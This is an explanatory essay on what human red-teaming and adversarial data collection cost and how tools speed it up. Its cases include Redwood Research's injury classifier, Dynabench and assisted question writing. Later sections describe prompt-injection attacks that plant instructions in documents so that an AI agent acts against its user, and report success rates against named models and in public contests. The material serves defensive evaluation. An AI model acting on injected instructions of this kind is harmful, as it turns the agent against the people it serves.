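# The cost of human labour in adversarial data collection, and ways to get more examples per hour

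## How people produce adversarial examples, and why the work is slow

In adversarial data collection, a developer pays people to deliberately write or choose inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong. The developer uses these inputs, called adversarial examples, to measure the model's weaknesses or train them away. Red-teaming is the broader term for deliberately searching for a model's failures in order to measure or fix them. The model under attack, here called the target model, may be a chatbot or a much smaller program that only sorts text into categories.

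A developer trains a model and hires writers, who try inputs on it until one produces a wrong result. Labellers other than the writer then check whether the writer has labelled that input correctly, because writers make mistakes and sometimes choose labels that are hard to justify. An input that passes this check is a confirmed example. The developer adds the confirmed examples to the training data, retrains the model and has the writers attack it again. If retraining has reduced the model's errors on such inputs, the writers need more time to find each new example.

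Suppose a caterer wants to keep peanuts off its menus and trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to check recipes. The classifier gives each recipe a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that peanuts are more likely. The caterer chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and the system blocks every recipe that scores above it. A label is the answer a person gives after reading the recipe. A recipe that includes satay sauce but never mentions nuts scores 0.03 and goes through. A labeller who knows what is in satay sauce labels it "contains peanuts", so it is a false negative, a harmful input that the classifier let through. If somebody wrote the recipe to get it past the classifier, it is also an adversarial example. The caterer could catch it by lowering the threshold to 0.02, but the system would then also block many recipes without peanuts, such as almond biscuits.

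### Why developers pay people to do this

Running the model on many ordinary inputs is cheaper than having people write adversarial ones, and it works well for finding common failures. Rare failures take far more trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed that a tester who wants confidence that a system fails less often than some rate ε needs at least 1/ε trials. If every trial fails independently with probability ε, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At n = 1/ε that chance is still about 37 percent, so a run without failures is weak evidence, and reducing the chance to 5 percent takes roughly 3/ε trials. The paper gives the example of a carmaker for whom a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The carmaker would have to drive at least 100 million miles to learn whether the car was worth selling.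 One of the paper's own test systems, a simulated humanoid trained to stand over 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting ten falls by chance would take about 1.1 million episodes, more than three times as many as its training.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In a million queries, a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time fails 1,000 times and one that is right 99.999 percent of the time fails 10 times, but a test of a thousand queries will often show no failures from either. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared current models that all exceed 99.9 percent accuracy and found that their estimated failure rates differed by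 a factor of up to 2.4.

All three works address the problem with automated methods. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same system, then used it to pick situations likely to cause failures. This found failures with 198 times fewer episodes in a driving simulator and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also concentrates its sampling on inputs likely to cause failures. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment.

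People are still needed because this kind of search has to check whether each trial succeeded, and many tasks that developers care about have no automatic test for that. In a simulator, the program can register that the car has hit the wall. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used a stand-in that a computer can calculate, such as the probability that the model produces one particular keyword. But no program can settle whether a message is insulting or whether a character in a story has just come to harm. If one could, developers would have little need to train a classifier for the job.

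Daniel Ziegler, who led the project used as the main case below, made this argument in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that an automated attack can alter a text until the classifier passes it, but then somebody has to confirm that the text still means the same thing. If another model could do that reliably, the developer should have used that model as the classifier. Filan objected that combining an attacking model with fresh human labels brings in new information. Ziegler agreed that his team had overstated the point, and said such a model could at least direct people to places where the classifier is probably wrong.

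I would be a mistake to read more into the argument than that.

 

The argument implies that people must judge the examples, but leaves open whether they must also write them. It also assumes that the developer has no better judge available, which is false if the developer guards a product with a small, cheap classifier but can afford to use a large, expensive model during training.

### Writing and checking are different jobs

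Writing an adversarial example takes invention and a willingness to fail repeatedly, while checking one only requires reading it and answering a question. Ziegler told Filan that people can check examples much faster than they can write them, and his team designed one of its three rounds of attacks to use that difference.

Checking is still a real expense, because so many apparent successes turn out to be invalid. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a project at Facebook AI Research and the University of North Carolina, the target model disagreed with the writer on 18.5 percent of the examples. Other people confirmed the writer's answer in only about half of those cases. The fooling rate, meaning the share of submitted examples that are valid and that the target model gets wrong, was therefore 9.5 percent.

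Writing and labelling also need different remedies. Software that suggests wording to writers doesn't speed up labelling. Software that turns one human example into ten removes most of the writing but gives labellers ten times as much to read, so labelling can become the main cost.

### From "build it, break it, fix it" to Dynabench

"Build it, break it, fix it" began as a scheme for writing secure software. In 2017 language researchers borrowed part of it, with one team building systems for analysing text and another constructing examples that broke them. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) replaced the expert breakers with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and added the retraining step.

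Their target was a classifier for offensive messages, first trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers had to submit messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn up to five points a session, with two tries for each point. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. Over three rounds of 1,000 examples each, the average score fell from 4.56 points to 1.6. When the researchers then let workers attack with replies inside a conversation instead of single messages, the average rose to 2.89 against the best classifier they had.

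In that design, a worker's own opinion was enough to score a point. Nie and colleagues made checking a separate job. Their task was natural language inference: given a passage and a statement, decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A writer received a passage and one of the three answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model chose another. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each try, and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Every statement that fooled the model went to two verifiers, with a third to break ties. The project discarded statements on which the writer and verifiers could not be reconciled. After three rounds, the training set held 162,865 examples. Most of these had not fooled the model, but the researchers kept them for training and put only verified failures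 in the test sets.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a public website where anyone could try to fool a current model and other people validated the results. The site opened with four tasks (language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection), which had gathered about 268,000 examples in total by the time of the paper. The organisers hired and trained analysts for the hate speech task because the judgements were too intricate for crowdworkers. Kiela and colleagues remarked that fooling a model was already harder than it used to be, and predicted that linguists who know how to probe a model's decision boundaries would become essential. *Dynatask* (2022) describes how other groups adopted the platform, including a team from Facebook AI and the University of Maryland that collected quiz questions.

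Dynabench kept to tasks where it is fairly easy to tell that a model got the answer wrong. Chatbots are harder to judge because a free-form reply can be bad in many ways and to many degrees. Even so, adversarial data collection had extended to chatbots by 2022, when *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, from the AI company Anthropic, released 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

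### The main case: Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a project in 2021 and 2022 whose target falls between these two kinds. A language model writes freely, and a classifier filters its output. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports in unusual detail who did what and how long it took, so later sections return to the project.

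Redwood wanted to practise for a future in which a single mistake by a powerful AI system could be catastrophic, so it tried to build a system that never fails in one particular way. As a stand-in for catastrophe, it chose a failure that ordinary people can recognise, a story continuation in which somebody is injured. The story generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained further on fan fiction, receives three sentences of fiction and proposes a fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters scores each proposed sentence. If the score is too high, the system discards the sentence and generates another, up to a hundred times.

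The team defined an injury as any harm to a living person or animal that is at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The new sentence had to introduce the injury or reveal it to be worse than the reader would have expected. A shared document covered the many edge cases that come up in fiction. Surge AI, the data-labelling company that provided many of the workers, gives the example of whether a zombie counts as a living person.

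To set the threshold, the team asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, then chose the strictest setting at which the filtered stories were still about as good. The finished system blocks any sentence that the classifier scores above about 0.2 percent. The writers who collected training examples could submit anything that scored below 5 percent, so the finished filter would have blocked some of the examples that "fooled" the classifier during collection. When the team later timed attacks on its final classifiers, it used the strict threshold but rescaled the display so that writers still saw 5 percent.

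The team first trained a classifier on 166,210 human-labelled story snippets. Injuries are uncommon even in fan fiction, so the team picked passages likely to contain them. Three rounds of attacks followed, and after each round the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

- **Unaided writers.** Contractors typed a passage and a final sentence into a web page that showed the classifier's score, and submitted the result if it scored low enough and they believed that it described an injury. A party that the journalist Kelsey Piper organised produced some more. This round added 1,492 labelled snippets to the training data.
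- **Machine paraphrases.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the human examples, and labellers checked the versions that the classifier passed, which added 12,514 snippets.
- **Writers with a tool.** Contractors started from an existing violent passage and rewrote it with the help of software that suggested changes, which added 4,904.

Surge AI looked for writers with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and the patience to keep attacking a model. Labelling involved more people. Over 100 took part, although 25 of them supplied more than 95 percent of the labels. New labellers had to match the staff's answers on ten snippets before they could start. Labellers did not know which source a snippet came from. Most training snippets got a single label. In the final tests, two people labelled each attack and a third settled disagreements.

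With this many people involved, collecting examples and retraining the model was slow. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) wrote that the team had updated the target model only once while the writers were using the tool. Many writers had found a simple tactic that worked and kept repeating it, and he thought that small batches with frequent retraining would have forced them to find others. For its next experiments, the team chose tasks that a computer can check, because the feedback comes much faster than it does from contractors.

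## What one confirmed example costs

To get a confirmed example, a developer pays for writers' hours and for labels. Careless writers and ambiguous rules raise both costs, because the developer also pays for rejected work.

Suppose writers hand in N submissions for checking. Each takes s hours to produce, counting the failed tries before it, and an hour of a writer's time costs w dollars, so the writing costs N·w·s. Each submission then gets k labels at c dollars apiece, which adds N·k·c. If labellers confirm a share v of the submissions, the developer ends up with N·v confirmed examples, and each has cost

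C = (w·s + k·c) / v

Studies usually report a writer's time per success, not per submission. Call that t. Since t = s/v, the formula becomes

C = w·t + k·c/v

In this version v affects t as well as the labelling, because t includes the hours spent on rejected submissions. If v falls from 80 to 40 percent and the writers keep working at the same pace, t doubles and so does the whole cost.

The formula leaves out recruitment, training for writers, the software they work in, and retraining the model. Retraining can take a lot of computing time. Ziegler and colleagues chose each of their final classifiers from 25 versions, each trained for 12 hours on a single graphics processor, which adds up to 300 processor-hours per classifier. That time doesn't depend on how many new examples a round has produced, so a team that retrains after every fifty examples uses far more processor time per example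 than a team that waits for five thousand.

### Redwood's figures

A Redwood blog post about the injury classifier put the cost of 13 minutes of a contractor's time at about $8, and of sampling and labelling 30,000 snippets at about $10,000. That is roughly $37 an hour for writing and 33 cents per snippet for sampling and labelling.

Writers without any special software took 20 minutes on average to beat the classifier as it stood before adversarial training. Redwood gave 89 percent of its training snippets a single label, so k = 1. Labellers agreed that 46 percent of the hand-written training snippets contained an injury, so v = 0.46. Then

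C = $37 × 20/60 + 1 × $0.33/0.46 ≈ $12.30 + $0.70 = $13

Writing accounts for almost 95 percent of the cost of a confirmed example. Free labels would have saved Redwood about 70 cents an example, less than it could have saved by cutting two minutes from the writing time. At $37 an hour, 33 cents buys 32 seconds of work, which is about how long it takes to read four sentences and click on an answer.

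After adversarial training, an unaided writer needed 44 minutes per example. The writing then costs about $27, and the whole confirmed example nearly $28. A budget of $10,000 buys about 360 confirmed examples, compared with about 770 against the original classifier. The 44 minutes is a rough estimate from a small experiment, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, or $19 to $41 of writing.

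All these dollar amounts are calculated from two rounded prices in a blog post. The paper gives no wages because, as Ziegler and colleagues explained in its checklist, they had contracted the labelling to a third party and had no access to the hourly pay. So $37 is at best what Redwood paid for an hour, and the writer may have received less. If the $8 covered the labels as well as the writing, the hourly rate was closer to $33.

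The calculation also mixes two stages of the project. The 46 percent is from the first round of collection, which used a looser threshold, and the 20 minutes is from a later timing experiment. Redwood's final test of tool-assisted attacks gives different values for k and v. About 10 percent of the adversarial examples needed a third label to settle a disagreement, so k was about 2.1. Labellers confirmed 84 percent, so v was 0.84. The labelling cost per confirmed example was therefore 2.1 × $0.33/0.84, or about 83 cents. Checking every example twice cost only about ten cents more per confirmed example than checking once had in the first round, because labellers confirmed a much larger share of the submissions.

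The cost per confirmed example doesn't account for the value of the rejected snippets, which Redwood also trained on as examples of harmless text. The cost per labelled snippet, confirmed or rejected, was about $6.

A bigger problem is that the $13 pays for whatever failure the writer happens to find, and many of Redwood's were borderline cases in which the reader has to infer the injury. A team member later needed around 40 minutes to find a blatant failure with the rewriting tool. That time would cost $25 at the contractors' rate, and more at a researcher's. The team also guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure in the final classifier. Three hours at the contractors' rate would cost $111.

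### The thousandfold saving

According to Redwood's blog post, the filtered story generator still produced an injury about 0.003 percent of the time before adversarial training. A tester sampling at random would therefore have to label about 30,000 sentences, at a cost of about $10,000, to expect one failure. A contractor with the rewriting tool found one every 13 minutes, for about $8. Redwood concluded that the tool-assisted attack was about 1,000 times cheaper.

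A reader objected that the tool should instead be compared with contractors working without it, who would also find failures far more often than 0.003 percent of the time. One of the researchers agreed and said the team had since run that comparison and found that the tool made contractors about twice as fast. The published averages show a slightly smaller speedup. Contractors took 20 minutes without the tool and 13 with it on the original classifier, and 44 without it and 26 with it on the final one.

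Finding one failure of the original classifier cost about $10,000 by random sampling, $12 with an unaided writer and $8 with a writer using the tool. Having a person deliberately look for failures cut the cost by a factor of about 800, and the tool cut it by a further factor of about 1.5.

Even the factor of 800 is a comparison between two different kinds of example. Random sampling finds failures that the story generator actually produces. Redwood let its writers make up the final sentence themselves, even one the generator would almost never write, because restricting them would have slowed them down a lot. Such examples may be fine for training, but anyone who wants to know how often the system will fail in ordinary use learns very little from 770 of them and still has to pay for the random sample.

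The $10,000 is also uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues based the failure rate on two missed injuries out of 2,447, and their confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007 percent. At the top of that range a tester would need about 14,000 labels, for less than $5,000, while at zero no number of labels would be enough. Their test set suggests that the real cost was higher. It held 100,033 snippets with two labels each, which at 33 cents a label comes to about $67,000, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three injuries. That is between $22,000 and $33,000 for every failure of a given classifier. A tester who only wanted to find missed injuries could spend less by labelling each snippet once and skipping the quarter or so that the classifier blocks, but deliberate search would still be hundreds of times cheaper.

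### How long other tasks take

Writers can be much faster than Redwood's when the target model is weak. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, showed crowdworkers a photograph and asked them to write a question about it that the model would answer wrongly. Workers needed an average of 5.25 tries and just under four minutes for each question that passed validation. The medians were lower, at 4 tries and 167 seconds, so a minority of difficult pictures raised the averages.

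The model had won the task's 2020 competition, but it scored only about 74 out of 100 on the standard test, so it already got roughly a quarter of ordinary questions wrong. Redwood's classifier, at its strict threshold, missed about one ordinary injury in 1,200. This difference in error rates probably explains most of the gap between four minutes and twenty, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

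When writing is this quick, labelling can cost more than writing. Two other workers checked every question that a writer claimed as a success, and a third broke ties. They confirmed 28,522 of 33,074 claims, or 86 percent. Sheng and colleagues then collected ten answers to each confirmed question as an answer key, so every finished question required at least twelve human judgements after it was written. At Redwood's rates, the writing would cost about $2.30 a question and the judgements about $4.10. The real prices may have been quite different, since these were crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the split between writing and labelling is the reverse of Redwood's.

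Adding writers to a session is an inefficient way to get more examples. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) timed themselves writing 100 questions about short passages on the Dynabench platform, sometimes alone and sometimes together on a call. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. Working alone, they spent about 26 minutes on each question that fooled the model, while pairs spent 46 minutes and groups of three almost 74.

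Those figures are in person-minutes, the length of the session multiplied by the number of people in it. By the clock, a pair took about 23 minutes per success and a trio about 25, so the extra people hardly sped things up. At $37 an hour, a success would cost $16 from one writer, $29 from two and $45 from three. Romero Diaz and colleagues still saw a benefit in pairs, who found the work less tedious. The study's counts are small (21 successes alone, 19 in pairs and 5 in threes) and predate the final human validation.

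In that experiment, the lone writers' success rate rose with practice from zero in the first session to 61 percent in the fourth, against a model that never changed. A developer who budgeted from the first session alone would have badly overestimated the cost, although frequent retraining of the model would undo some of that improvement. The platform also missed some successes, because it marked the model's answer correct whenever enough of its words matched the writer's answer, even if the model had left out something essential. It recorded five of the lone writers' successes as failures this way. Counting those five lowers the time per success from 26 minutes to about 21.

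With chatbots, the cost of an example again depends on what counts as a success. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people from groups that face stereotyping each had 45 minutes to get a language model to behave harmfully. They made 82 attempts, averaging nearly seven exchanges each. Evaluators judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous, which gives about 17 minutes per success. If a developer's rules also count the ambiguous ones, the figure falls to about 13 and a half minutes. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants scored effort highest on average, ahead of mental demand and well ahead of time pressure, so the rate may not hold over an eight-hour day.

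### What experts cost in 2026

The clearest recent price comes from a test of a defence against prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document or web page to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) recruited seven experienced red-teamers through a specialist company. Their 144 hours of work cost about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They made 2,894 attempts, of which 386 succeeded, so each success took 22 minutes and cost about $52 on average. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, so there were no labels to buy and C is w·t.

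A success took about as long as the 20 minutes Redwood's unaided writers needed, but it cost four times as much because the hourly rate was four times as high. The $139, like Redwood's $37, is what the buyer paid, and some of it may have gone to the company that found the experts.

The $52 average also hides large differences in how hard the targets were to attack. An attempt counted as a success if it worked on any one of four models, with or without the defence. Zhang and colleagues then measured how many of 42 banking scenarios the whole collection of attacks could compromise on each model. Without the defence, the attacks compromised 41 scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and six on Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.7. With the defence, they compromised three on Haiku and five on Opus. The exercise cost $20,000 and most of its successes were against easier targets,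 so a developer interested only in Opus would have got a handful of compromised scenarios for that money.

The table below collects these figures. The Redwood prices are inferred and cover only writing. The times aren't strictly comparable, because Romero Diaz and colleagues counted successes before validation.

| Source and task | Difficulty of the target | Working time per success | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
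| Sheng and colleagues: questions about photographs | Missed about a quarter of ordinary questions; 38% of writers' questions validated | 3 min 46 s | Bonus only for verified questions |
| *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*: harmful chatbot replies | 63% of attempts succeeded | About 17 min | – |
| Ziegler and colleagues: injuries in fiction, before adversarial training | Missed about 1 in 1,200 ordinary injuries | 20 min | About $37 an hour; $12 per success |
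| Ziegler and colleagues: the same task, after adversarial training | Same miss rate on ordinary text, but harder to attack | 44 min | About $37 an hour; $27 per success |
| Romero Diaz and colleagues: reading comprehension, one writer | 43% of questions succeeded | 26 min | – |
| The same task, two writers together | 51% succeeded | 46 min | – |
| The same task, three writers together | 36% succeeded | 74 min | – |
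| Zhang and colleagues: prompt injection by experts | 13% of attempts succeeded on at least one of four models | 22 min | About $139 an hour; $52 per success |

### Prizes instead of wages

A developer can also offer prizes and let anyone try. It then knows the maximum bill in advance and pays nothing for hours spent on failed attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. The organisers rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a model. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues paid, the same money would buy about 1,240 hours of expert work and 3,300 successful attacks. Leaving aside the cost of running the platform, a contest with a pool of that size is cheaper if it produces more than about 3,300 usable attacks.

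Not every successful attack is usable, because contestants have every reason to submit small variations on whatever worked last time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another public contest, whose organisers removed duplicates and then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. This left a benchmark of 2,679 attacks covering 41 behaviours. Buying that many at $52 each would cost nearly $140,000, and attacks collected under an hourly contract would also need some sifting.

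Paying for the best entry is another way to limit costs. In the competition behind *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Apart from further prizes for the top scorers, a challenge cost the organisers $200 whether one person solved it or many did. That is cheaper than paying $52 per success once a challenge has at least four successful entries. A program did the scoring here too. Without one, the organisers would have had to pay people to check every entry, including those from contestants who won nothing.

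Several developers can share the cost of one contest, since contestants can attack many models on the same platform. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes a recurring contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre for AI standards, and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also one of several laboratories sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in software that companies deploy. Each sponsor pays only part of the prize money, but if a laboratory's model is the hardest to break, most of the successful attacks may again be on other laboratories' models.

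## Tools that help people write attacks faster

Writing attacks was Redwood's main cost, so the team had the most to gain from speeding it up. After the first round of adversarial training, contractors found the classifier harder to beat, and the team built them a rewriting tool.

### How Redwood's rewriting tool works

The tool shows the contractor a violent passage, which the contractor has to rewrite until the classifier's score drops below the 5 percent limit. A reader must still clearly find an injury in the last sentence. The classifier rescores the text during editing, so the contractor sees at once whether a change has helped.

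The tool highlights in yellow the words that are likely to matter most to the score. Inside the classifier, each token (a word or part of a word) is a list of numbers called an embedding. The tool calculates how fast the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. If f is the classifier's output and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the token's saliency is the size of the gradient of f with respect to eᵢ:

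sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖

High saliency shows that the score is sensitive to a word, but not which replacements would lower or raise it. The contractor can click on the word to get a menu of replacements. A separate fill-in-the-blank language model suggests the words, and the tool sorts them by how far each would lower the score. Clicking between two words opens a similar menu of words to insert. Contractors can also ignore the suggestions and type whatever they like. Ziegler and colleagues credit the idea of highlighting influential words to an earlier tool for writing trick questions, but they added the ranked replacements themselves.

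Each suggested word fits its own gap, but after a dozen replacements the story may be nonsense, or nobody in it may be hurt any more. The contractor has to notice and repair this. The team published a log of one rewrite against the classifier trained on hand-written examples. Suggested replacements produced most of the drop in the score, and two manual edits raised it. The passage scored 67 percent at 3:27 pm. Suggestions cut that to 27 percent by 3:35 and 6.6 percent by 3:42. The writer then added a clause by hand, which raised the score to 11 percent. More suggestions cut it to 0.59 percent at 3:46, and a manually rewritten ending raised it to 7.2 percent. By 3:50, after more suggestions and some tidying, the score was 0.2 percent and the writer submitted the passage.

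### The time it saved

In the final evaluation of the classifiers, contractors clocked in before they started, and the software clocked them out after five minutes without activity. The team divided the total working time by the number of successful rewrites, so the averages include time spent on failed attempts. Contractors worked with a different classifier each day and didn't know which one it was. A smaller experiment compared their times with and without the tool. The brackets in the table give 95 percent confidence intervals.

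| Classifier under attack | Without the tool | With the tool | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adversarial training | 20 min (16–24) | 13 min (12–14) | 1.5 times |
| After adversarial training | 44 min (31–67) | 26 min (24–29) | 1.7 times |

Dividing the slowest plausible time without the tool by the fastest plausible time with it gives a speed-up of 2.0 for the original classifier and 2.8 for the final one. These upper estimates are far below the speed-up of about ten times that one of the researchers had guessed for the word menu in an online discussion before the team ran this comparison.

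Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* accepts the smaller figure for the weak examples that contractors were finding, but suggests that the gain would be much bigger for severe ones. A researcher got a blatant injury past the classifier by going over the passage several times and swapping many of its words for the best available replacement, which would be very slow by trial and error without a menu. The argument is plausible, since a hint of an injury may start with a fairly low score, while the score for an explicit death has to drop much further, but nobody timed an unaided search. The researcher took 40 minutes with the tool, so a tenfold gain would mean nearly seven hours without it. If the "several hours" that the team guessed for an unaided search means three, the tool is four or five times faster, but that estimate is based on one successful attack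 and a guess.

At the $37 an hour inferred from Redwood's prices, the measured speed-up saves about $4 an example against the original classifier and $11 against the final one. About 3,040 of the tool-assisted rewrites in the training data contained an injury. If the tool saved seven minutes on each, it saved 355 hours in total, or $13,000 before subtracting the cost of building it. The real saving could be smaller, because writers collecting training data had a looser threshold to beat than those in the timed attacks.

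The tool helps more as the target improves. Adversarial training added 24 minutes to the time a writer needed without the tool, and using the tool cut 18 minutes from that longer time. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it, which matters to a developer who wants to keep the same people. Redwood didn't test the features separately, so it's unclear whether the yellow highlighting helped or the menu accounted for the whole benefit.

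### Assistants that propose whole questions

A generative annotation assistant goes further than Redwood's menu by proposing a complete example, which the worker can accept, edit or reject. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested this on reading comprehension. Crowdworkers read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and marked the words in the passage that answered each one. The assistant was a language model trained to write a question from a passage and an answer. After marking an answer, the worker could press a button to get a suggested question and press it again for another.

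Most of the workers earned a bonus for each valid question that the target model got wrong, though they could also submit questions it got right. Three other people checked each question. The target was the strongest reading-comprehension model on the Dynabench leaderboard at the time, and unaided workers rarely beat it.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing which suggestions to show:

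- Likely questions are the ones to which the assistant itself gave the highest probability. They tend to be simple and well formed.
- Uncertain questions are the ones on which the target model had the least confidence in its answer.
- Missed questions are the ones where the target model's answer had the fewest words in common with the intended answer. They look like ready-made attacks, but some are simply bad questions.

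They also varied the assistant's training data. One version trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of ordinary reading questions. Another trained on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool earlier models, and a third trained on both. Some workers also got a suggested answer along with the suggested question.

There were twenty settings, and each produced 2,000 validated questions. Workers had no assistant in two of them, one where they tried to fool the model and one where they just wrote questions. In three settings they had an assistant but no model to fool, in nine they had an assistant and tried to fool the model, and six more added suggested answers.

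The table compares unaided workers with the three settings that combined suggested answers with an assistant trained on AdversarialQA. In all four, workers were trying to fool the model. The last two columns give the scores, out of 100, of new models trained on the resulting questions.

| Help given to workers | Median time per question | Fooling rate | Time per confirmed fooling example | Score on a hard test | Average score on twelve other datasets |
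| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Answers and likely questions | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 988 s | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Answers and uncertain questions | 49.9 s | 7.80% | 854 s | 38.9 | 56.3 |
| Answers and missed questions | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s | 36.2 | 55.2 |

Bartolo and colleagues report that with missed questions, the time per confirmed fooling example fell from 81 minutes to 11, a factor of about seven. (Dividing the median time by the fooling rate gives different numbers.) Most of the gain came from the fooling rate, which rose fivefold, while the median time per question fell by 28 percent. The paper's summary reports a time reduction of over 30 percent and a more than fivefold rise in the fooling rate, but these figures come from different settings. The largest reduction in time per question, 37 percent, came with likely questions, which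 raised the fooling rate only threefold.

Without suggested answers, the median question took longer with the assistant than with no help in six of the nine settings, presumably because workers had to read a difficult suggestion and decide what to do with it. But more of the questions succeeded, so the time per fooling example was lower than for unaided workers in all nine. Adding suggested answers cut the median time per question in all six settings where it was tried, and the time per fooling example in five of them.

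Workers who weren't trying to fool a model also produced fooling questions faster with an assistant. They took 1,760 seconds per fooling example when an assistant trained on SQuAD suggested questions that the model had answered incorrectly, compared with 4,863 seconds for unaided workers who were trying to earn the bonus for fooling it.

This explains why the gain was so much larger than Redwood's. A Redwood contractor started with a passage that the classifier caught and had to lower its score. A worker shown missed questions started with one that the target model had already failed, and mainly had to decide whether it was a fair question with a correct answer. Bartolo and colleagues remark that with suggested answers the job is close to checking. Redwood's contractors also kept working on each passage until it beat the classifier, while an unaided crowdworker could submit an easy question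 and move on, so the crowdworkers' fooling rate had far more room to rise.

### The fastest setting did not train the best model

The hard test in the table consists of questions that people had written to fool BERT, an earlier language model. All three assisted settings scored higher on it than the unaided one. Among the three, though, the score fell with the time needed per fooling example, from 40.3 at 988 seconds to 38.9 at 854 and 36.2 at 668. A developer who chose the setting with the lowest time per fooling example would have got the weakest of the three models on this test.

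That developer wouldn't have saved any working time either. Every training set contained 2,000 questions, whether or not they had fooled the target, and likely questions took the least time each. Even with missed questions, fewer than one submission in ten fooled the target, so most of the training set was questions that hadn't. A model probably learns less from an odd or clumsy question than from a clear one. Time per fooling example is the right measure for a developer who needs failures for a test set, but a poor one for a developer who plans to train on everything the workers write.

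Bartolo and colleagues give one score per setting with no margin of error, so small differences mean little. On a second hard test, with questions written to fool a stronger model, training on the likely questions gave a score of 30.7, against 30.3 for the missed ones. The four-point gap on the first test is harder to dismiss. It grew to seven points (43.4 against 36.4) when the researchers added 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions to each training set.

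The assistant's help also lowered some scores. Training on unaided adversarial questions gave the best average of all twenty settings on the twelve other datasets, at 58.8, and the best score on the easiest of the three adversarial tests. Adding SQuAD questions to the training data removed most of the difference. The model trained on likely questions then averaged 59.7 on the twelve datasets, against 60.1 for the model trained on unaided questions, and kept its lead on the hard tests.

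A more serious limitation is that the assistant behind these gains was trained on AdversarialQA, which is also the source of the hard tests. Assistants trained only on SQuAD raised the fooling rate too, but models trained on the resulting questions scored between 27.7 and 31.1 on the first hard test, below the 34.2 achieved with unaided workers' questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the assistant reproducing the style of earlier human attacks in questions that a new model then learns from, so a developer starting a new task without a collection of human-written attacks shouldn't expect the same benefit.

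### Language models as red-teaming partners

Since 2024, researchers have given red-teamers general-purpose language models as assistants. The best comparison of red-teaming with and without this help is in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, for which Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Most of the students had never done any red-teaming. Each worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first. In the assisted version, a language model suggested attacks, flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies and drafted the report.

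The students succeeded on 11 of 248 attempts (4.4 percent) without help and 51 of 310 (16.5 percent) with it. Since 71 people working for 12 minutes comes to 852 minutes, a success took about 77 minutes unaided and 17 with help. As with the reading questions, the improvement came mostly from a higher success rate, since the number of attempts rose by only a quarter. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no successes with or without it.

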